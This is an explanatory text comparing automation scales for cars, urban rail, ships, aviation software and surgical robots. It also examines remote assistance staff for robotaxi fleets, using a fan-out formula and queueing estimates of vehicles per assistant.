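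The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The operator had a working brake, a clear duty to watch the road and probably enough time to act, so she shared the blame. But Uber had chosen the delay, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and cut the crew. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The safety board had assigned responsibility much more widely than the criminal courts did.

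### British legal roles in place of levels

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines autonomous travel without using SAE's levels. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A level 2 car doesn't meet this definition, however well it drives, because its driver has to watch. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously and do so safely and legally. The government must also set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

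The Act then gives duties to people and organisations:

- An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives itself.
- A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but does not have to watch while the system is driving.
- A licensed operator takes responsibility for journeys without a user-in-charge.

Suppose the woman from the earlier example is reading while her authorised car drives, and it goes through a red light. She is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drove, and regulators can pursue the authorised entity. She is still responsible for things like insurance. If the car issues a transition demand, she has to take over within the time allowed. She loses her immunity when that time ends, even if she is still reading.

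The Act is therefore clearer than J3016 about who answers for an offence, but the woman still needs just as much time to take over. If regulators allowed too little time, the law could make her responsible before she was able to take control, which is close to what Elish describes.

A separate UK law, passed in 2018, covers compensation. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove which piece of software failed. The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

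### Hands, eyes and other ways to describe the job

Critics of J3016 object mainly to how people read it. Kim and colleagues review research that found that only levels 0 and 5 are clear to consumers, who are unlikely to encounter a level 5 car soon. Stayton and Stilgoe, whom they also cite, argue that numbering the levels makes automation look like steady progress in which more is always better. SAE rejects that reading, but people naturally expect level 4 to be better than level 2.

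The scheme is also poorly suited to describing people and machines that work together. The motorised steering wheel in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment let the driver and the software steer at the same time. J3016 could specify that the driver is still responsible for watching the road, but not how strongly the wheel pushes or how easily the driver can resist. Some researchers have therefore tried to adapt Sheridan's ten levels to cars, although a later review found that those levels also cause confusion.

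One popular alternative labels the levels by what a driver can stop using. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, gives "hands off" for level 2, "eyes off" for level 3 and "mind off" for level 4. These labels are easy to remember, but hands are a bad guide to the driver's duties, because only some level 2 systems require hands on the wheel, while all of them require the driver to watch. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a course text, warns readers not to take "hands-free" literally.

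Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, uses three modes instead, and BASt has adopted them for communicating with the public. In assisted driving, the driver is fully responsible. In automated driving, the vehicle is responsible until it prompts the driver to take over again. In autonomous driving, the driver does not have to intervene. Assisted driving covers both level 1 and level 2, so the technical distinction between them is lost, but it matters little to a driver who has to watch the road in either case.

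In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), law professor William Widen and Carnegie Mellon University engineer Philip Koopman proposed four modes for assigning liability: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. The testing mode would separate the Tempe car from a finished driverless taxi, a distinction that J3016's levels do not make. Courts still have to decide how to assign liability in the seconds when a car changes modes.

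SAE defends J3016 by saying that it provides basic terms and leaves details to others. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a representative compared the document to a constitution, with specialist groups writing their own definitions consistent with it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for J3016's tenth anniversary, argues that the document gave engineers a common vocabulary and expanded to recognise people's roles.

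Some critics agree with SAE about what J3016 says. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021) called for an end to the levels, but quoted the researcher Liza Dixon, who used J3016's own text to show that the levels are not a race and that "L2+" is meaningless. The new 2026 descriptions may reduce the confusion because they mention supervision directly. Kim and colleagues, who based their own recommendations on a workshop with only seven experts, concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to produce.

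The levels are useful shorthand for engineers when accompanied by the operational design domain. Drivers need simpler information: whether to watch the road, whether the car may prompt them to take over, and how long they will have to respond. A driver who has learned the definition of "Level 3" can tell the first two from the label, but not the third.

### Cars on sale and rules for the next ones

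Level 3 cars have spread slowly. Kommersant names Honda as the first manufacturer to sell one, in 2021, though Honda offered only 100 cars, on lease. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. In January 2026, Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs.

Supervised systems are much more common. Companies including BMW, Ford and Tesla sell level 2 features, and Tesla now includes the word "Supervised" in the name of its Full Self-Driving system. A separate UN rule, Regulation 171, has covered these "driver control assistance systems" since 2024 and keeps responsibility with the driver. According to Kommersant, no system had reached level 5 by early 2026.

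In June 2026, governments formally approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). It addresses automated driving more generally than Regulation 157, which covers one kind of feature on one kind of road. Participating countries still have to put the new regulation into their own law.

China has also released a mandatory national safety standard, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, from the Russian motoring site Motorpage, reports that it covers levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Systems must be as safe as an attentive and skilled driver, and outside organisations will check them on test tracks, on roads and in simulation. Manufacturers must use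 their websites and the cars' screens to explain the level of automation, its limits and the driver's role.

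## 2006–2026: scales for rail, ships, aircraft and surgery, and why they do not convert

SAE's levels for cars are the best-known scale of automation, but other sectors, including urban rail, shipping, aviation software and surgical robotics, have their own. Many of these scales also include a "level 3" or a "level 4". The levels do not convert from one scale to another as miles convert into kilometres, partly because the scales were designed to describe different things about the machines.

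### Grades for urban trains

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, published grades of automation for urban rail in its standard IEC 62290-1 (2006). The standard describes the functions of the systems that manage and control metro trains, so that operators and suppliers can specify them in the same terms. Each grade divides these functions between staff and the system. In simplified form, the grades are:

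| Grade | Accelerating and braking | Keeping the track ahead clear | Doors and departure | Emergencies on the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Driving on sight | Driver | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 1. Non-automated | Driver, within a speed limit that the system enforces | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 2. Semi-automated | System | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 3. Driverless | System | System | Usually an attendant on board | Attendant on board |
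| 4. Unattended | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both |

London's Victoria line has operated at about grade 2 since it opened in 1968. A driver in the cab closes the doors and starts the train, which then drives itself to the next station. The Docklands Light Railway is at grade 3, because each train carries an attendant who can drive it if necessary. Copenhagen's metro, which opened in 2002, is at grade 4.

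"System" here includes physical barriers as well as software. A fence or platform doors can keep people off the track, so a grade 4 train may not need to recognise pedestrians. "Unattended" describes only the train, and staff in a control room may still respond to a fire alarm or talk to a stuck passenger.

### Four degrees for ships, and the code that dropped them

In 2018, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) began to check which of its existing rules could apply to ships that sail with few people on board or none. It used four degrees of autonomy, which the National Academies reproduce:

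1. Seafarers on board operate the ship, and some operations may be automated.
2. People at another location control the ship, and there are seafarers on board.
3. People at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Control moves to another location between degrees 1 and 2, and the crew leaves between degrees 2 and 3. The computer does not have to make any more of the decisions until degree 4. This order is odd for a scale of autonomy, but it suited IMO's purpose. IMO's rules had always assumed that a ship would have at least a minimum crew on board, so lawyers needed to know when that assumption stopped being true.

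IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code classifies ships' operation by "modes of operation" rather than by degree of autonomy. These modes describe whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. For each such function, the ship's documents should identify the person or software that performs it, who supervises it, and where each is located. The code divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, much like the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000.

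The mode can change from one phase of a voyage to the next. In every mode, one human master is responsible for the ship at any given time and should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Anyone who can control the ship's navigation should have an override that is simple, takes effect immediately and does not depend on the system it overrides.

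Under the code, operators should also be "always ... able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. Research on the out-of-the-loop problem suggests that this will be hard for someone who has watched a calm sea for five hours. The code recommends giving operators "ample time" to understand the situation but does not specify how much.

The code is currently voluntary. It took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, and governments will use it to gain experience before they write a mandatory version, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The timetable has already slipped once. The *MASS Position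 paper* (2023) from IACS, an association of the organisations that certify ships, gave the first half of 2026 as the date for adopting the mandatory code.

### Levels for artificial intelligence in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote its levels to help companies get approval for aviation software that uses machine learning. In December 2021, it published guidance for level 1, in which software assists people. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) refined that guidance and added level 2, which EASA associates with automatic decisions under human oversight. Level 3 covers more advanced automation.

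Each level has two parts. Suppose that an airliner has to divert because of a storm, and that software helps with the choice of airport:

- At level 1A, it collects and analyses the weather reports.
- At level 1B, it also recommends an airport.
- At level 2A, the pilot directs the decision and the software carries it out.
- At level 2B, the software chooses the airport and starts the diversion, while the pilot supervises and can overrule it.
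- At level 3A, the software decides and acts, and the pilot steps in only after an alert.
- At level 3B, it decides and acts without supervision.

The levels are based on how much authority the person has over a decision. That authority is full up to level 2A and shrinks above it. Each level applies to a single piece of software, so an aircraft could carry several applications at different levels.

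EASA's guidance is about machine learning, so it leaves out a great deal of automation. A conventional autopilot can land an airliner in thick fog, but it has no level under the guidance if engineers wrote all its rules by hand. A program that uses machine learning to highlight storms on a map is at level 1A. Comparing the two by EASA level would wrongly suggest that the autopilot is not automated.

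These levels do not yet have the force of detailed aviation rules. In November 2025, the agency opened a three-month consultation on general guidance for trustworthy AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the guidance to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented the 2025 text as a proposed amendment, along with a proposed third issue of its concept paper.

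### Levels for surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots in *Medical Robotics* (2017), an article about the regulatory, ethical and legal questions that more autonomy would raise:

- **Level 0, no autonomy:** the robot follows the surgeon's movements, perhaps scaling them down.
- **Level 1, robot assistance:** the surgeon has continuous control, and the robot gives some guidance, such as the virtual fixtures described earlier.
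- **Level 2, task autonomy:** the surgeon starts a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot performs it while the surgeon monitors.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** the robot generates a strategy, and the surgeon selects or approves it.
- **Level 4, high autonomy:** the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** the robot performs an entire operation without a surgeon.

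Yang and colleagues were interested in when a robot stops being only a device and starts to practise medicine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine largely to other bodies. The steps in their scale therefore closely follow the surgeon's decisions. They do not cover where the surgeon is, although the operator's location would matter a great deal on a ship.

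Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a similar scale that starts at level 1. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including new versions of older robots:

| Level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Robot assistance | 42 | 86% | 13 |
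| 2. Task autonomy | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5. High and full autonomy | 0 | 0% | – |

Of the three robots at level 3, one cuts bone for knee and hip operations, one takes samples from the prostate, and one removes hair follicles for transplants. The bone-cutting robot, TSolution One, comes with software that designs a plan for each patient. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

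These figures count models, not operations, so a robot that surgeons use every day has the same weight as one that few hospitals own. The large share at level 1 also depends on where the scale starts. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci, a widely used robot that the surgeon steers from a console, at level 1, while *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts it at level 0. If the da Vinci were counted at level 0, some of the other 41 robots at level 1 would presumably be counted there too.

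The FDA has not used the levels to decide how strictly to regulate these robots. Lee and colleagues point out that the agency places them all in the same moderate-risk class. It also prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description does not easily fit a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

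### Four machines in one table

One simple way to convert the scales is to measure how far up its own scale each machine stands. If the lowest step is *a* and the highest is *b*, a machine at step *s* has a position of

(*s* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

A ship at degree 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 is therefore two-thirds of the way up. The four machines come out as follows, with a robotaxi at level 4 of J3016:

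| Machine | Scale | Step | Position | Who guides it from moment to moment | Who is on the spot |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Rail grades, 0–4 | 4 | 100% | System | Passengers |
| Robotaxi | J3016, 0–5 | 4 | 80% | System | Passengers, if any |
| Remotely controlled ship without crew | IMO degrees, 1–4 | 3 | 67% | A person on land | Nobody |
| Bone-cutting robot | Lee and colleagues' levels, 1–5 | 3 | 50% | System, following a plan the surgeon approved | The surgeon |

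The ship ranks above the surgical robot, even though a person steers the ship and software steers the robot's cutting tool. The ship would come last if we ranked the machines by who guides them, but would tie for first if we ranked them by how few operating staff are on site.

Even a single machine's position can change. *Surgery 4.0* places autonomous bone milling at level 4 on a six-level scale, which would raise the surgical robot from 50% to 80%, the same as the robotaxi. The difference comes partly from how much of the operation is being rated. *Surgery 4.0* uses level 4 for cutting the bone, one step of a knee replacement, which the robot carries out under supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* uses it for robots that perform complete procedures with minimal human intervention.

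The car and rail scales do not convert either. SAE puts airport people movers at level 4, one level below the top of the car scale, but a similar train with no staff on board is at the top of the rail scale. The rail scale has no equivalent of J3016's level 5 because trains are only expected to run on rails.

A remotely controlled ship has very different positions even on scales written for ships. Suppose that a person on land makes every decision and nobody is on board. Going by the definitions that the National Academies collected, the ship would be at these levels:

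| Scale | Level of the ship | Position |
|---|---|---:|
| IMO | Degree 3, on a scale from 1 to 4 | 67% |
| Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships | A1, "human directed", on a scale from A0 to A4 | 25% |
| British code of practice | Level 1, "operated", on a scale from 0 to 5 | 20% |
| Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships | "Remote control", in the lowest of four rows | 0% |

The Norwegian scheme is a grid whose rows describe how much the ship decides and whose columns describe whether there are people on the bridge or elsewhere on board. It separates two things that IMO's degrees combine. The British code recommended using its levels alongside IMO's degrees, which makes sense because the two schemes describe different things.

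RoboticLab's course text tries to convert directly between the scales for cars, aircraft, ships and spacecraft. It puts J3016's level 3 and IMO's degree 3 in the same row, and says that in both, the system performs the task and a person intervenes when needed. This description fits the car, whose software drives until it alerts a person to take over. It doesn't fit a degree 3 ship, which people control from another location and whose software may only relay their commands.

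### When the crew leaves before the computer decides

Arithmetic cannot convert one scale to another because the scales put the same changes in a different order. On the rail scale, software takes over the driving (grade 2) before the last member of staff leaves the train (grade 4). On IMO's scale for ships, the crew leaves (degree 3) before software takes over the decisions (degree 4).

Software controls a grade 3 train with an attendant on board, while a degree 3 ship has nobody on board and a person controls it remotely. Automating control and removing the people on board are separate changes, and each of these levels involves only one of them, so neither is further along. Any table that lines up the two scales from lowest to highest has to put one of these changes in the wrong place.

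IMO's degrees are also inconsistent about crew. Degrees 2 and 3 differ in whether a crew is on board, but degree 4 does not specify whether anyone is. A ship that navigates itself with four engineers in the engine room could have the same degree as an empty one, although only the first needs cabins and lifeboats.

Other steps depend on what the person has to pay attention to. At J3016's level 3, the person in the car may look away from the road until the car prompts them to take over, but at level 3 in Lee and colleagues' review, the surgeon watches the bone-cutting tool as it works. A surgeon who applied J3016's definition of level 3 might look away while the tool is cutting.

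Levels 3 and 4 for cars differ in whether a person or the system is the fallback. IMO does not use the fallback to separate any of its four degrees of ship autonomy, and the mandatory parts of a ship's plan for failure could be the same at degrees 3 and 4. For surgical robots, the surgeon is the fallback at every level marketed so far.

### Tracks, streets and bones

Even if all the scales counted the same thing, the same number would be much harder to reach on some than on others. A metro's owner can fence off the line, so the train only has to control its speed. A robotaxi shares the street with cyclists, roadworks and children. The metro ranks higher in the table because its owner has removed most of the decisions that the robotaxi's software has to make.

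A bone-cutting robot's environment is also orderly, because staff prepare it. Before cutting begins, the surgeon approves a plan and matches it to the position of the patient's bone, so the robot works on one object in a known place. The ship has the most empty space around it, but it must follow the same collision rules as crewed ships, whose movements it cannot control.

The National Academies report that people in the maritime sector do not think the automation levels used for cars transfer directly to ships, because the operating environment is so different. The objection has some merit, but a different environment does not by itself rule out a shared scale. ALFUS, for example, scores the environment separately, which a scale with a single number cannot do.

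### Where each machine can stop

The word "fallback" can cover very different emergencies. If a metro train at 72 km/h brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it stops in 20 seconds and 200 metres. The signalling system keeps the train behind further back than that, so a stopped train is usually safe. But a burning train in a tunnel may be safer if it continues to the next station, where passengers can get out.

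A robotaxi can also stop in seconds, but it may stop in front of a fire engine. A large cargo ship may need more than a kilometre to stop, and wind and current can then carry it towards rocks. IMO's code therefore lets a ship have several "fallback states", each planned in advance. A ship might drop anchor in shallow water but hold its position with its engines in deep water.

A surgical robot can stop cutting almost at once, and the surgeon may be able to finish by hand. But the patient is still under anaesthetic with an open wound, so stopping helps only if somebody in the room has the skill to continue.

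An aircraft in flight can't respond to a failure by stopping, as a metro train can. Suppose an airliner's automation fails 20 minutes from the nearest suitable runway. Somebody or something has to fly it there and land it. If no pilot can, the automation has to keep working after part of it has failed. Moving from "a person handles failures" to "the system handles failures" could therefore mean adding a brake command to a train, but a complete set of backup flight controls to an airliner.

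### Twelve minutes or two seconds

The time available to intervene also determines whether human supervision is useful. Two ships six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 12 minutes. A robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h takes about 2.2 seconds to reach a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. A surgical cutter moving at 5 millimetres per second takes two seconds to reach a nerve 10 millimetres away.

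If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to understand a situation, the ship's supervisor still has eleven and a half minutes to act, but the other two cannot help in time unless they were already watching closely. A scale that gave all three machines the same level because "a person supervises and can intervene" would be misleading for every machine except the ship.

Ships do not always have this much time. In a crowded harbour, another vessel may be only 200 metres away, so an arrangement that works on the open sea may fail there an hour later. This is one reason to describe each phase of a voyage separately.

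### Many functions and several regulators

Each machine in the table performs many functions, and its level usually describes only one of them. The surgical robot is at level 3 because of how it plans and cuts, but it does not open the leg, close the wound or decide whether the patient needs a new knee. A remotely steered ship may have an engine that has regulated itself for years. The same problem led the Defense Science Board to reject levels for military systems.

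A level is also a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. Their review places both a robot that removes hair follicles and a robot that mills a thigh bone at level 3, though mistakes by the two would have quite different consequences.

Each scale omits some of this for good reasons. A metro operator deciding how to staff each train needs to know when the attendant can leave. IMO needed to find rules that assumed a crew. EASA has to decide how much evidence to require before software can share a pilot's authority, and a hospital's lawyers want to know who made the medical decision. A scale that suits one of these purposes will often group together cases that need to be separated for another.

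Adding more levels would not produce a universal scale. Just five yes-or-no questions, such as whether staff are on board and whether someone has to watch, allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. Some would make no sense, but regulators would not all accept one ranking of the rest.

### The case for a common vocabulary

Shared terms would still be useful. The same companies may supply sensors or software to several sectors, and the EU AI Act applies some of the same ideas about human oversight to very different products. Accident investigators could also learn more from each other. The out-of-the-loop problem affects pilots, drivers and ship operators, but a ship designer is less likely to find a useful study if it uses different words for the same job.

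RoboticLab similarly defends levels because they create expectations about who is responsible for sensing, deciding and acting. Regulators, insurers and courts need such expectations. A hospital buying a robot needs to know what its surgeons must do, and a description such as "some autonomy" is too vague for that. But only someone who knows the scale a level number came from can learn this from the number.

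Some terms are already spreading between fields. IMO's code uses J3016's term "operational design domain" but explicitly includes internal events, such as the failure of a component. The code also defines a separate "operational envelope" for the ship as a whole. One system can therefore leave its domain while the ship stays within its envelope. The ship is then in a "degraded state" but does not need its fallback.

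The meaning of "fallback" has shifted too. In J3016, it is something that a driver or system does. In IMO's code, a fallback state is a condition that the ship enters, and the "fallback response" is the actions for entering and leaving it. These differences are manageable if the documents define their terms, as both of these do, and they are easier to notice than a difference between two meanings of "level 3".

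### What to list instead of a number

A description that worked across sectors could take one function at a time, in one phase of the work, and list:

- who or what gathers the information, analyses it, decides and acts;
- who supervises, where they are, and what they can see apart from the system's own output;
- the conditions in which the arrangement applies;
- how much time a person has to intervene, and how long people took in realistic tests;
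- what happens if the system or the supervisor fails, and where the machine can safely stop or wait;
- who is responsible for the result.

IMO's form for recording a ship's arrangements comes close to part of this. It has a row for each function and mode of operation, and a separate table for each phase of the voyage. An imaginary ship with nobody on board might have these entries:

| Phase | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
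|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Software, on board | Remote operator, on land |
| Open sea | Running the engine | Software, on board | Remote engineer, on land |
| Harbour approach | Avoiding collisions | Remote operator, on land | Master, on land |
| Harbour approach | Running the engine | Software, on board | Remote engineer, on land |

Under the old degrees, this ship might have gone from degree 4 to degree 3 as it approached the harbour. The table shows that only one function moved from the system to the remote operator, who went from watching to steering. The owner can use this to plan the handover and check that the operator will have enough time to study the traffic before taking over.

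Other parts of the form cover the ship's operating limits and fallback states, but the form has no column for how long a supervisor has to act. Someone could fill it in correctly even if a remote operator had eight seconds to prevent a collision and usually needed 20.

The same list would describe the bone-cutting robot quite differently from the ship. Software guides the cutter along a plan the surgeon has approved. The surgeon stands nearby, can see the tool directly as well as on the monitor, and may have only a second or two to stop it. If the robot fails, the surgeon has to be able to finish the operation. A hospital could conclude from this description, but not from the label "level 3", that the surgeon must stay in the room and keep practising the manual technique.

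The drawback is length, since a ship with six functions and three phases would need 18 rows, and a buyer may prefer a single number. A number can be a reasonable summary of those rows within one sector, where everyone uses the same definitions and similar machines. But a port that receives both driverless trucks and crewless ships would need the rows to decide how many people to keep on duty and what each should be ready to do.

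## Since 2020: driverless fleets and their remote staff

In October 2020, Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. Besides steering, a taxi driver works out how to get past a badly parked lorry, talks to the police after a crash, and notices when a passenger leaves a door open. Robotaxi companies have moved much of this other work to distant offices, just as the owners of crewless ships move work to control centres on land.

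Much of the public information about these offices comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator. In February 2026, he sent 14 questions to seven companies that operate or test driverless vehicles. His Senate office summarised and criticised the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

### Driving, advising and watching

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. In fleet monitoring, staff watch many vehicles and deal with routes, cargo, passengers and the police, but take no part in the driving.

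| | Remote driving | Remote assistance | Fleet monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually starts it | A vehicle that cannot free itself | A request from the vehicle | The start of a shift |
| What the person does | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path | Checks on vehicles and talks to people on the scene |
| Who or what drives | The person | The vehicle | The vehicle |
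| Effect of an extra second's delay | Possibly a crash | Usually a longer wait | Usually very little |

Aurora's driverless trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A remote assistant can only make suggestions, which the truck follows only if it finds a safe way to do so. By contrast, Tesla's remote staff can take over a stationary robotaxi as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), so that nobody has to travel to the car to move it.

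Waymo has a tool that falls between driving a car remotely and advising it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo had used the tool only in training.

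One office may do several of these jobs. The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* describes staff who monitor Bot Auto's operations, provide cargo information, and can switch on a truck's hazard lights or help shut it down when a police officer asks. The company calls them remote assistants, but most of that work is fleet monitoring.

### One request, from question to answer

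Suppose a Waymo robotaxi turns into a street and finds a lorry unloading across its lane, with traffic cones around it. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a request for help works roughly like this:

1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. It stays in control and keeps working on the problem.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of question.
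3. The assistant studies the scene and replies, for example by suggesting a path around the lorry.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to a general pool and waits for a request from any other car.

Waymo has published a video in which a car waits before taking a path suggested by a remote assistant because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Waymo also told Senator Ed Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help by themselves before an assistant answers.

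Other companies divide the decision a little differently. Motional's car, for example, stops, sends a description of the situation and proposes a plan, which the remote assistant can approve or replace. The assistant might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded pick-up area. This resembles level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, where the computer acts if the person approves, except that Motional's system can still choose not to act after the person approves.

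Companies also have to plan for times when remote staff do not answer or cannot help. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. If Motional's assistants cannot solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it stopped and the company may send staff to fetch it.

Communication delay matters less for these fleets than it did for the undersea vehicles of the 1970s. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 for those in the Philippines. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres during the half-second round trip to the Philippines, which would be a serious problem for a person steering it. But when a stationary car needs several seconds of somebody's attention, the round trip to the Philippines hardly matters, even though it takes a fifth of a second longer than one to an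 American office.

### Wrong answers

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites a case that casts doubt on this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

The car's final check on a remote assistant's instructions works best against collisions and worst against mistakes about what a sign, a gesture or a flashing light means. If an assistant draws a path through a wall, the sensors detect the wall and the car can reject the path. But the car often requests help because its software cannot reliably interpret a signal, so it has little basis for recognising a wrong answer, however carefully the other steps are engineered.

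Remote assistants also have a difficult job. They mostly avoid the long, uneventful watching that worried Bainbridge, because vehicles send them requests for help. But they haven't seen what happened in the minute before each request, and may have only seconds to understand the scene. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, so it has to make sure they don't sacrifice correctness for speed.

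### What the ratios count

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best-known figures: about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles. Other companies have disclosed different things:

| Company | What it disclosed | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2026 | About 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 vehicles | How many of the vehicles were on the road |
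| WeRide | 40 vehicles per operator, up from 10 a year earlier | Whether an operator watches vehicles, answers requests or both |
| Cruise, 2023 | One assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles | How much other staff, such as roadside crews, also helped |
| Tesla, 2026 | Offices in Austin and Palo Alto, but no ratio | The number of staff and how often they help |

WeRide is a Chinese robotaxi company. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi business until GM stopped funding it in December 2024. In 2023, Cruise said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

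How a company counts its staff can greatly change the ratio of vehicles to people. Keeping 70 desks occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes 294 people working 40 hours each. A count of all 294 would give Waymo about ten vehicles per employee. If a third of its cars were parked or charging, it would have about 29 active vehicles per person on duty.

The staff also do different jobs. Waymo's 70 people include its Event Response Team, which deals with crashes, the police and towing, so fewer than 70 are free to answer ordinary questions. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports that some Tesla robotaxis still had a human monitor on board or in a car following behind. A company could improve its remote ratio by putting more people in the cars, without improving its software.

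Laws may also set the ratio of vehicles to remote operators. Human Progress (2026), an advocacy site, claims that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. If so, a rise in a Chinese company's ratio could reflect the relaxed rule as much as any change in its cars.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers on human-robot teams, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can look after, which they call fan-out:

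vehicles per person = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Suppose each vehicle can drive for ten minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes one minute. While the first vehicle drives alone, a remote assistant has time to help ten others, so one person can look after 11 vehicles.

The formula also works backwards. If one assistant looks after 43 vehicles and each intervention takes 30 seconds, each vehicle must be able to go without help for

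(43 − 1) × 30 seconds = 1,260 seconds, or 21 minutes.

This is the shortest interval at which one person could keep up, so Waymo's cars may need help much less often. The 30 seconds is an assumption, since Waymo says only that its cars typically get an answer in "a matter of seconds".

Now suppose requests suddenly become five times as frequent, so a vehicle can drive alone for only 4.2 minutes (252 seconds). One assistant can then look after (252 ÷ 30) + 1 = 9.4 vehicles, and a fleet of 3,000 would need about 320 assistants instead of 70.

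If the company has no extra staff, a queue forms. Each assistant can answer two requests a minute, so helping all 43 vehicles once takes 21.5 minutes. In that time, each vehicle drives for 4.2 minutes, gets help for half a minute and waits for the other 16.8, so about 34 of the 43 vehicles are waiting at any moment. The fivefold rise in requests therefore cuts the time vehicles spend driving by about 80%.

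Even on a normal day, the formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that each request arrives just as the assistant finishes the last one. Real requests bunch together, and a vehicle that asks at the wrong moment has to wait. If we keep the same averages but let both the gaps between requests and the length of each intervention vary at random, a standard queueing model gives these waits for one assistant:

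| Vehicles per assistant | Share of the time the assistant is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 46% | 22 seconds |
| 30 | 67% | 49 seconds |
| 43 | 90% | 143 seconds |

When one person covers 43 vehicles, the average wait is more than two minutes, although that number is just manageable according to the formula. To keep waits short, a company has to leave its assistants idle much of the time, which makes its ratio of vehicles to assistants look worse.

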